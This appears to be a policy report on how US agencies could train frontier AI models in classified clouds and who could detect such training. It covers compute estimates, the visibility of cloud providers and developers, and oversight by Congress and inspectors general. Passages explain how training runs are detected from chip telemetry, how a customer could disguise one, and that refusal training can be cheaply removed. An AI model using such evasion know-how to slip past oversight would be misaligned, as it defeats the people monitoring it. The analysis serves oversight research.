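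In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia announced a more specific plan, to put 100,000 GPUs on secure Amazon infrastructure for work "classified at Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above". DISA defines no level above IL6, so "above" presumably means Top Secret. Amazon did not say where the GPUs would be, when installation would be finished, or whether they would use part of the 1.3 gigawatts.

The same announcement covered 2 million additional GPUs for Amazon's worldwide network in 2027 and 2028. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) identifies these as Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips and describes the government machines as part of the wider expansion. If so, classified customers would get about 5 percent of the total, and most or all of their chips would probably arrive in 2027 or later.

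CoreWeave's agreement with Leidos could add another supplier of GPUs, and government work would make CoreWeave less dependent on a few very large customers. Constantin's remark that clearance, not chips, was the constraint referred to what keeps a commercial provider out of this market. The May shortage suggests that agencies lacked both chips and suitable buildings. A secure facility designed for analysts at desks may have far too little power or cooling for thousands of GPUs, so accreditation alone would not make it a training site.

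| Computing capacity | Stage | What is public about its size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing classified regions run by Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google | Running | No GPU counts |
| NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud | Established in June 2026 | No GPU count |
| Amazon's government expansion | Construction due to begin in 2026 | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, including unclassified GovCloud |
| Amazon and Nvidia's classified machines | Planned | 100,000 GPUs |
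| CoreWeave and Leidos | Announced in July 2026 | No GPU count |
| AI Arsenal | Funding requested | $29.5 billion for government-owned infrastructure |

Amazon has also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Defense One. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the full amount would pay for more than four times the H100 time needed to perform 10^26 operations. But an agency can spend credits on chip time only if the region has free chips.

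### How long 10^26 operations would take

Nvidia rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the same precision used for the earlier H100 figure of 10^15. Nvidia often advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes the chip can skip half of the arithmetic, which developers can rarely arrange during training.

If 100,000 of these GPUs run at 40 percent of their rated speed, the calculation is:

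100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 10^20 operations per second

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

An agency would be unlikely to get all 100,000 chips at once, and its engineers might not reach 40 percent efficiency. Large clusters lose time when chips fail or wait for data, and a team with little experience of training at this scale would probably lose more. The table shows how many days the run would take with fewer chips and lower efficiency.

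| GPUs used | At 40 percent of rated speed | At 30 percent | At 20 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 15 days | 23 days |
| 25,000 | 46 days | 62 days | 93 days |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 154 days | 231 days |
| 5,000 | 231 days | 309 days | 463 days |

Newer chips and lower-precision training would shorten these times. Rubin GPUs can do about 4 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision, which would cut 12 days to about 7. Developers do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process about twice as fast.

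Competition from other users matters more than these refinements. Agencies asked for the new chips mainly to test and run commercial models, and thousands of analysts may want to use those models every day. Setting aside 10,000 of the 100,000 GPUs for a four-month training run would be enough to cross the threshold, and would leave the analysts with 90 percent of the capacity.

Matching the largest commercial models would be harder. Leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so estimates for 2026 are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold each year, and at that rate the largest of 2026 would have used around 2 × 10^27. All 100,000 GPUs would need about 58 days to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 and nearly eight months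 to train one on the 2026 scale. The planned machines could train a model that was at the frontier in 2025, but keeping up with companies that are adding millions of chips would be hard.

### If the chips are at several sites

These calculations assume that all the GPUs in a run can work as one machine. Amazon has two Secret regions and two Top Secret regions, and it may divide the 100,000 GPUs among them. If it divided them equally, each region would have 25,000 and could perform 10^26 operations by itself in about 46 days at 40 percent efficiency.

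Combining regions is harder because the chips have to exchange updates to the model during training. In the simplest method, each site processes different text, works out how the model's parameters should change, and sends those changes to the other sites. Each site then averages the changes and updates its copy of the model before starting the next step.

For a model with 500 billion parameters, one set of changes stored at two bytes per parameter is a terabyte. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 80 seconds. If 10,000 GPUs were training this model on 20 million tokens per step, each step would need only about 6 seconds of computing, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

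Faster links, data compression or exchanging changes less often would reduce the wait. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, the example above would have 50 minutes of computing for every 80 seconds of transfer. The researchers tested the method on small models, but separate copies of a very large model might diverge and learn less from the same amount of computing.

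Classification also makes it harder to split a training run across sites. Secret data leaving a secure building must normally pass through approved encryption equipment, which limits how fast the sites can exchange updates. Secret and Top Secret regions are on different networks, and the guarded gateways between them are designed to inspect transfers, not to carry terabytes every few minutes. An agency could get around this by training a model in a Secret region, then moving it to a Top Secret region and continuing there. The operations from both stages would still count toward a threshold that covered the whole training process.

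### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Defense Department was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Companies would train a copy of an existing model in a data center accredited for classified projects, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The department would own the data, though company employees with the right clearance might see it in rare cases.

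The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models on classified networks had until then processed secret documents without learning from them. When an analyst asks a model to summarize an intelligence report, the model's parameters stay the same, so it retains nothing from the report for the next user. Training on the report changes the parameters, so the model may later repeat details from it to someone who has never seen it. The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed.

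Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a single model for the whole department could give people information they are not cleared to see. The department could train a separate model for each group, but each would need its own training and would contain less information than a shared model.

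Engadget named OpenAI and xAI as likely participants. In May the department announced agreements to bring more companies' AI onto classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer says these agreements cover the military's use of the technology, but does not mention training on secret data. No public report appears to confirm that such training has started.

### How much computing an adapted model needs

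The March plan would adapt an existing model, which takes much less computing power than training a new one. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, and adapting a model usually involves the same number of parameters but far fewer tokens. The model has already learned language, programming and general knowledge, so it only has to learn what the new material adds.

Suppose a company adapts a 500-billion-parameter model using 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports, equivalent to perhaps 15 million pages:

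6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^22 operations

That is 0.03 percent of the 10^26 threshold. A single rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs could finish the job in about five days. Even with a trillion tokens, more usable text than most agencies are likely to have, the company would reach only 3 percent of the threshold.

Reinforcement learning could use much more computing power. In this method, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the results, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates its own training material, so the amount of computing does not depend on how many documents an agency owns. A long effort to teach a model hacking or military planning could therefore become a large training run even with little classified text.

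Whether an adapted model crosses a threshold depends mainly on which computing the rule counts. Under a rule like California's, which adds the original training to later changes by the same developer, a large commercial model may be over 10^26 operations before the classified work begins. If a rule counts only the new work, almost no ordinary adaptation would come close.

A small training run can still produce a model that deserves attention. Commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons, but others can undo much of that training with little computing. An agency may have good reason to do this, since its analysts need to study weapons, but the resulting model would be more dangerous if somebody stole or misused it. Training on nuclear weapons data could also give a model knowledge that no public model has, even if the model were much smaller than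 the leading commercial ones.

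## What the cloud company and the model developer can see

The company that runs a classified cloud region would almost certainly notice a customer using 10,000 chips for four months. But the employees who would notice are engineers with security clearances, who are not allowed to tell most of their colleagues. The developer of an AI model may see even less. For example, once Anthropic's models are running on the Defense Department's classified networks, Anthropic cannot see what the department does with them.

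### What an ordinary cloud region records

Cloud companies learn a lot about their customers without reading their code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of this information could help enforce AI rules, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers. Billing records are the most reliable, because customers can hardly falsify them. They show what kind of machines a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Names, addresses and login locations are easier to fake.

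Providers also monitor the machines to keep them running. They track power use and the traffic between machines, and they measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster. Some also record how busy each chip's processor is and how fast data moves through its memory, among other readings. Providers generally don't open a customer's files without permission unless they have to do so to keep the system working or comply with the law. Without the files, a provider cannot tell which data went into a model or what the model is for.

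A provider can estimate a customer's total computing from billed chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed, or more precisely from hardware readings. Neither method shows how the customer divided that total, which may have gone to training five small models or to no training at all.

This limitation matters more in a classified region, where an agency may reserve machines for a year at a time. Suppose an agency reserves 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs so that its analysts can query a chatbot. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips could perform:

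10,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the 10^26 threshold. Billing records alone would therefore flag the agency even if it had trained nothing.

### Telling training from other work

To find out whether the chips are training a model, the provider has to look at their activity. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between them and little traffic to outside networks.

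Training produces distinctive traffic because thousands of chips exchange updates, computing and communicating in a repeating cycle. An organization that runs a finished model for its staff usually makes many copies, each on a small group of chips, and the copies rarely need to exchange data. Demand also rises and falls with the working day.

Researchers have had some success in sorting jobs automatically. One group used a public dataset of readings from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster to build software that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Other groups did about as well at sorting supercomputer jobs from power use alone. Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to commercial clouds, because the researchers had mostly created the example jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. A 5 percent error rate may also be too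 high if every alarm goes to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers also ask large customers to declare what they are running, then check the declaration against the readings.

The error rate would matter less in a classified region, because only a few customers could run a job that large and a cleared engineer could investigate each such job. The provider could also develop its detection software in its commercial regions, since DISA expects the classified hardware to closely match the commercial hardware.

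Changes in training methods since 2024 have made training harder to detect. Developers now put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning. While the model attempts tasks during this training, the chips behave much as they do in ordinary use of a finished model. The main difference is that the training software keeps sending new parameters to every copy of the model, which ordinary use doesn't require. Methods such as DiLoCo also reduce the traffic between sites that a provider would look for, although chips within each site still exchange data constantly.

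Air-gapped regions exchange no data with the internet, so engineers can't use internet traffic to help tell whether a customer is training an AI model. They would have to check whether the chips are answering requests from the agency's own users. Some government customers also run scientific simulations, which can look like training because they can occupy thousands of chips in step for weeks. Readings from the chips should help distinguish the two, because nuclear weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

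A customer can also disguise a training run by changing the pattern of its work, which usually slows the run somewhat. An agency that wanted to hide a run from its provider could more easily restrict the readings to a few cleared people.

### What changes behind the air gap

A cloud provider's headquarters can collect usage data from its commercial regions anywhere in the world, and a compliance team could search that data for large training runs. The team would see no data from a classified region unless the customer agreed to release it. For example, the operations centers and ticketing system for Oracle's National Security Regions are on the classified side.

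The engineers in those centers have the readings but are not free to pass them on. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, promising never to give classified information to anyone the government has not authorized to receive it. The agreement makes no exception for employers, and unauthorized disclosure can be a crime. The recipient needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that they require the information for authorized government work. A vice president with a Top Secret clearance would probably not qualify if the purpose was to check whether a customer is following the company's AI policy.

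A company with a facility clearance has at least one cleared senior manager who is responsible for its classified work. Other directors can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information. If the training run belongs to a special access program, even the responsible manager needs separate permission to learn about it.

The agency decides which facts about a program are classified and tells the contractor in writing, so usage data is not automatically classified. The agency might treat the number of chips as unclassified but the fact that they are training a model as classified. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal more than they do separately. A month-by-month list of one agency's chip rentals could easily qualify.

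Headquarters still has some information, because employees without clearances may well order the chips, arrange the electricity and record the revenue. Amazon publicly announced its plan for 100,000 classified GPUs. Financial records can also reveal the scale of secret work without showing its purpose. In July 2025, for example, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told investors it had lost about $950 million on a classified program in its aeronautics business, but did not say what the program was.

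The table separates what the wider company can know from what only its cleared staff can know. Providers have not published their rules for handling such data, so some entries are inferences from the separation that Oracle and DISA describe.

| Information | Staff without clearances | Cleared operations staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips delivered and power supplied to the site | Probably | Yes |
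| Total government payments | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Which agency has which chips, and for how long | Only if the agency permits it | Yes |
| Power use, network traffic and chip activity for each job | No | Yes, if they collect it |
| Code, data and purpose | No | Only if the customer tells them or asks for help |

This division also affects any rule that applies when a provider "knows" about a training run, as Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have done. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception for an employee who owes someone else a duty not to tell the company. A provider could therefore argue that it did not know about a training run even though its engineers had kept the run going for months. A rule would have to place its obligations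 on the cleared part of the company to close that gap.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a cloud company losing track of an intelligence customer involved an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. It did not involve a US classified region or, as far as is publicly known, AI training.

Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the defense ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied.

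In August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. Microsoft had built the unit a separate area within Azure. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands alone, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200.

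Microsoft then hired a law firm to investigate, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the investigators had used business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, without opening the customer's files. The records supported parts of the press reports by showing how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith added that the reporters had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

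Microsoft therefore had evidence of the scale of the work all along, but acted only after outsiders explained what it was for. Some local staff may have understood sooner. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told the purpose, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Microsoft denied that it had known about the surveillance.

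Senior Microsoft executives worried that staff in Israel had hidden key details about the work with Unit 8200, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Arab News. Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that the head of Microsoft Israel left in 2026 after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work for the defense ministry.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* includes a plan to review how the company manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The plan suggests that Microsoft saw a possible conflict between employees' duties to a government and to the company, though it did not say that a clearance had stopped anyone from speaking up.

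If this could happen in a commercial cloud, headquarters should find it even harder to follow what happens in a US classified region. Reporters would also find it harder to get sources and documents. The comparison is limited, though, because stored audio files look much like any other stored files, while a large training run has signs that an engineer can recognize.

### Anthropic and the strike in Iran

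Anthropic's case did involve classified networks, but it again concerned the use of a model, not its training. Anthropic makes the Claude models but does not run the cloud that hosts them for the military. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a 2024 deal under which Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the secure software and cloud services that put Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks.

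The clearest evidence of what Anthropic can see comes from its lawsuit over the department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the monitoring software cannot block anything. Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model. Its contract bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those bans.

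In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had good reason to play down its access, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage its own models. But the government, which had the opposite interest, gave up its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The lack of access is therefore about as well established as anything in this area. The Washington case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

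In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reported an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike, on February 28, killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using Claude at the time in Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir. Amodei believed that the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web pointed out that it is hard to see how he could know that without knowing how the military had used the model.

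The hosts may know more than Anthropic does. Amazon's cleared staff could see how many chips Claude was using, and Palantir's might see which parts of Maven used it. Some of the evidence may not last long, though. According to German, operators often set secure AI systems to erase questions and answers at the end of each session. An agency may keep separate logs, but the developer would have no right to see them.

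With the same lack of access, Anthropic would have no technical means of noticing if an agency trained Claude further. The agency might need help to do so, because training a model requires access to its parameters, and a host can let customers query a model without giving them that access.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI tried to keep more visibility when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company will run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, including classifiers that check whether the department is crossing agreed limits. Cleared OpenAI engineers will work with the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The department cannot put the models on devices in the field, where OpenAI could not see how they were used.

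OpenAI published this account while facing heavy criticism, and released only parts of the contract. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that the company had yet to build some of the planned technical safeguards. The agreement also does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, which are among the customers classified regions exist to serve. Those agencies would need a new contract.

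In principle, OpenAI can learn much more than Anthropic about how the military uses its models. But only cleared employees will learn it, and they will be bound by the same secrecy rules as other people with clearances. OpenAI has said that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. For that to work, a cleared researcher who found a violation would need to report it to somebody with both a clearance and the authority to act. If no such person existed, the researcher could object internally but could not explain why. OpenAI has not described how it would handle this.

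The published terms cover how the department uses OpenAI's models but do not mention training runs. Software that screens questions and answers would not detect the department training a different model on other machines in the same region. OpenAI's staff would know about training only if they did it themselves, as they might under the Defense Department's plan to have AI companies adapt models on classified data.

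### Whether a provider could miss thousands of chips

Skeptics of these worries can point to the physical scale of a large run. A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would draw about 20 megawatts for almost four months. The provider's staff would have to connect the machines, cool them and replace failed parts.

Large training runs are interrupted often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a run on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted almost five times a day. A customer with that many interruptions would need constant help from the provider's engineers, who would quickly learn that all the chips were working on one job. The engineers would probably recognize the job as training, and could estimate its size well enough to tell whether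 it was anywhere near 10^26 operations.

A provider could assign monitoring to people who have the right clearances but lack the skills to do it. ProPublica found this problem in Azure Government, Microsoft's unclassified government cloud, where cleared "escorts" supervised engineers who had not passed background checks. Many of the escorts lacked the expertise to follow what the engineers were doing. This problem is less likely to matter for a large training run, because a company could not keep 10,000 GPUs working without skilled people on site or in the region's operations center.

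A provider running the machines for an agency almost certainly has employees who know about a training run above the threshold. The company's leaders are much less certain to find out. They may see only that an agency has reserved a large number of chips, and the invoice would look the same whether the agency was training a model or running one.

The reply also fails for smaller jobs. The kind of training agencies are most likely to do is adapting an existing model to their documents, which might occupy a single rack of GPUs for only a few days. Engineers would have little reason to notice it.

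The reply also doesn't cover machines that an agency runs itself. If an agency installs Google's air-gapped platform in its own building and manages it with its own staff, Google may know little more than how many machines it sold. Microsoft described the same limited visibility into software on its customers' own servers.

Where the provider does run the machines, its cleared staff could make a useful report without reading any customer data. The report could give the agency's name, the number of chips, the dates and an estimate of the operations performed. Some newer chips may eventually let a customer supply part of this information in a more trustworthy form. They can keep work encrypted during processing and issue a signed statement about it, such as how much computing it used. Heim and colleagues thought this promising but noted that nobody had fully tested it in commercial use. Such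 a short statement would also be far easier to clear for release from a classified network than months of usage logs. Without a change in the rules, however, the staff could give any of this information only to someone the government had already authorized to receive it.

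## Who inside the US government could see a training run

No published US law or directive specifically requires an agency to tell anyone outside it that it is training a large AI model. Several officials and committees could still find out, because they approve computer systems, control budgets or have a legal right to ask questions. The congressional intelligence committees have the strongest claim to this information, since agencies must keep them informed of intelligence activities even when the committees don't ask. The Commerce Department, which would have received the reports under most of the federal proposals, has no claim to it.

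### Inside the agency

The people running the project would certainly know about a training run, as would the contracting and budget staff who obtain and pay for the chips. The head of the agency would very likely know about a run that occupied 10,000 chips for four months, if only because other offices would be asking for the same chips.

The authorizing official must approve the system used for training, under ICD 503 in an intelligence agency and under Defense Department Instruction 8510.01 in the military. Once a cluster is approved for developing models, engineers can start new training runs without another approval unless something changes the security risk. Loading a more sensitive kind of data might change it, but using more operations in a training run probably would not. The official can ask about any run but may have no reason to.

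The agency's chief information officer is in a similar position. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) ordered every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, a category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and classified information. Agencies must update the inventory each year and make it available to the director of the NSA, and it must include at least the number of systems. An inventory that gave only this number would not distinguish a cluster that had trained five frontier models from a classified email server, because each would count as one system.

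### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

For a while agencies also had rules written specifically for AI. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), along with a framework for how national security agencies should govern AI. After that year's election, the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the new administration might rescind, replace or keep the memorandum.

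On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework existed because NSM-25 called for it, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the Biden memorandum as outdated and burdensome. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

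The framework would have revealed little about training even while it was in force. It required agencies to list their "high-impact" uses of AI each year and report them to the president's national security adviser. A model still in training has no use to list yet, and a research model might never have one that qualified.

Its replacement may have the same limitation. NSPM-11 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The committee sets security rules for such systems across the government. The policy and a classified annex were both due by September 3, and neither appears to be public.

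The instruction was to govern AI "use" and to stay close to OMB's rules for ordinary civilian systems where appropriate. Those rules require a yearly inventory of AI uses, including some still in development. If the classified version works the same way, a model that an agency is training to translate intercepted calls could be listed before it is finished. A general-purpose model would be harder to list by use, and the civilian inventories do not include the number of operations used in training.

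Under NSPM-11, agencies must generally end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who grants an exception must tell two presidential advisers in writing within 30 days. The memorandum also lets agencies develop AI internally where a commercial product would not be suitable, but it doesn't require comparable notice of that decision.

Two of its other instructions could indirectly spread knowledge of a training run. The president's science adviser and OMB had to draw up a plan for secure AI computing facilities, working with the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence (DNI) and the NSA. These officials should therefore know where the large classified clusters will be. Agencies also had to begin setting up shared exchanges for data and models by early October. An agency that chose to put its own model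 on an exchange would reveal that the model existed, but only after training it.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that national security agencies rely on computing infrastructure and models that private companies built. Nguyen sees this dependence as the problem the memorandum is meant to manage. That concern helps explain why far more of the memorandum deals with what vendors might do to the government's AI than with what agencies should tell each other about their own.

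### The intelligence director, the defense secretary and the NSA

The Director of National Intelligence oversees 18 intelligence organizations and develops their combined budget under section 102A of the National Security Act. The act does not require an agency to notify the director of a training run. But a director who sees an unusually large request for chips can ask what they are for, and an agency that needs the director's support for its budget has good reason to answer.

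The defense secretary has firmer control, because federal law gives the secretary authority over the whole Defense Department, which includes the NSA and half of the intelligence organizations overall. The secretary can order any of those organizations to disclose a training run, but someone has to raise the question with the secretary first.

The NSA director is also the National Manager for national security systems. NSPM-12 lets the director request whatever information that job requires from other agencies. The director may also examine an agency's systems for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit, after informing its chief information officer. An NSA team inspecting a cluster for this purpose could easily notice that it was training a model. But the NSA has no general mandate to investigate AI projects, so an agency could object to questions unrelated to security.

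The same memorandum has separate rules for intelligence clouds. The committee on national security systems must ask accredited cloud companies how agencies should configure their services securely, but the request may not cover services for compartmented intelligence missions. The CIA and the committee must negotiate over the commercial cloud that the CIA provides to other intelligence agencies. Under a closing provision, the memorandum gives nobody authority to interfere with the means of collecting intelligence or carrying out covert action. Under these provisions, the CIA would have several grounds for keeping the NSA out of a training project.

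### The NSA's tests of other people's models

The NSA examines AI models, but its public program is aimed at companies. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the voluntary testing program that followed the June 2026 order, although the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

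The cost of this work is hard to establish because the NSA's budget is classified. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on July 20 that its annual authorization bill would significantly increase funding for accessing frontier models and using them in intelligence and cyber missions. The committee gave no amount, and money for using models is different from money for testing them.

Congress has been adding to the duties of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which leads much of this work. Last year's intelligence act requires the NSA to issue guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, according to *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by the vendor Carahsoft. The House's new bill would write the center into law and expand its role. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version would have the center share threat information with frontier developers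 under a three-year pilot program and offer outside researchers a facility for security research, including tests of models before deployment.

These measures do not require the center to examine models that agencies train themselves. It would be well suited to the task because it has cleared staff and experience with dangerous capabilities. But the NSA is one of the agencies most likely to train a large model, and the center would then be testing its own agency's work.

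### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking within their agencies. The Inspector General Act gives them access to their agencies' records, and separate laws give similar powers to the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community. The intelligence community's inspector general may also question contractors' employees directly, which would include the cleared engineers who run a classified region.

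The defense secretary, the CIA director and the director of national intelligence may each block an inspector general's investigation on specified national security grounds, but Congress must then receive an explanation. An attempt to keep an inspector general away from a training run could therefore alert Congress to the run. The more common obstacle is that an inspector general who doesn't know about the run will not put it on the year's audit plan.

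A worried engineer could supply the tip under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The Act lets employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. The cloud company's staff can therefore lawfully report a concern without going through their employer. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require inspectors general to explain within seven days how a whistleblower can approach the committees securely. The committee rejected a further whistleblower amendment from Senator Ron Wyden by nine votes to eight.

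The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has weaker powers of access. Title 31 of the US Code entitles it to agency records, but it cannot sue for those that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 114, agencies should also generally withhold information from GAO reviews of core intelligence work, including collection, analysis and funding.

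GAO has more success with management questions. In December 2025 it reported serious reliability problems in the DNI's data on security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee endorsed those findings and ordered GAO to audit how intelligence agencies support the screening of Chinese applicants for student and research visas. A committee could ask for a similar audit of classified AI clusters, covering how agencies share the chips and whether they keep adequate records. Such an audit could reveal a large training run without examining the intelligence behind it.

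### What Congress must be told

Sections 501 and 502 of the National Security Act require the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones it is planning. The committees may also request any information they need for their work. Intelligence Community Directive 112 gives agencies examples of what to report, such as collection methods that differ markedly from earlier practice and unusual spending decisions that would concern Congress.

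If the CIA trained a frontier-scale model for the first time, the cost and novelty would probably make it a significant activity. But the law does not mention AI training or set a threshold for computing operations, so the CIA would be the first to judge whether a training run qualified. The committees would probably never hear about an adaptation that took five days on a single rack of chips, even if it produced a dangerous model. Agencies may also consider the need to protect exceptionally sensitive matters when deciding what to disclose.

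A training run at an Army research laboratory might not be an intelligence activity. The armed services committees would then oversee it, but they do not have as broad a right to current information as the intelligence committees. Congress instead requires notice of particular events. For example, the defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but no similar deadline applies to training a model that could carry one out.

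The appropriations committees approve agencies' funding, and they can demand an explanation of any request and refuse to fund it. What they see depends on how an agency describes its spending. A request for "AI computing" might pay for a training run, a chatbot for analysts or both. An agency that already had the chips might not need to request new money for a training run.

The Senate Intelligence Committee says the classified annex listing intelligence spending amounts goes to the appropriations committees and the president. Any senator may also review it under the Senate's rules, so if it named a training program, all 100 could in principle read about it, though few have staff cleared to help them understand it.

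Congress normally passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defense act, as it did in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). That act also directed the Defense Department to set up a team to assess the AI models the department uses and develop a common way of doing so. The team would be a natural reader of training-run reports, but the act does not provide for such reports.

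This year's intelligence bills would let Congress see more of how agencies use AI. The Senate committee approved its version 14 to 3 in May, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists stronger oversight of AI among its purposes. The most relevant section would require the DNI to report regularly to the intelligence committees on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them. Because reports are tied to deployment, one could arrive months after training had finished, and an agency that kept a trained model in a laboratory might never have to report it.

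The House bill would instead prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. This could be more useful for finding a training run, because chips and electricity have to appear in someone's accounts. The House Intelligence Committee also wants to penalize agencies that have never passed a full financial audit, which has been required since 2014. Accounts that can't pass an audit are a weak basis for tracing how an agency used its chips.

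Duties to inform Congress work only if agencies comply. The intelligence act for fiscal 2025 required the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary to form a group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says that the group did not exist and that intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". The committee has also complained of late notice when agency heads declassify secrets. Both requirements ask less of agencies than reporting a secret AI program would.

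### How special access programs shorten the list

The DNI, the defense secretary and a few other department heads can create a special access program, which is open only to individually approved people. Without that approval, an agency's ordinary authorizing official, auditors and budget staff may be unable to see the work, and the program may have its own officials in those roles.

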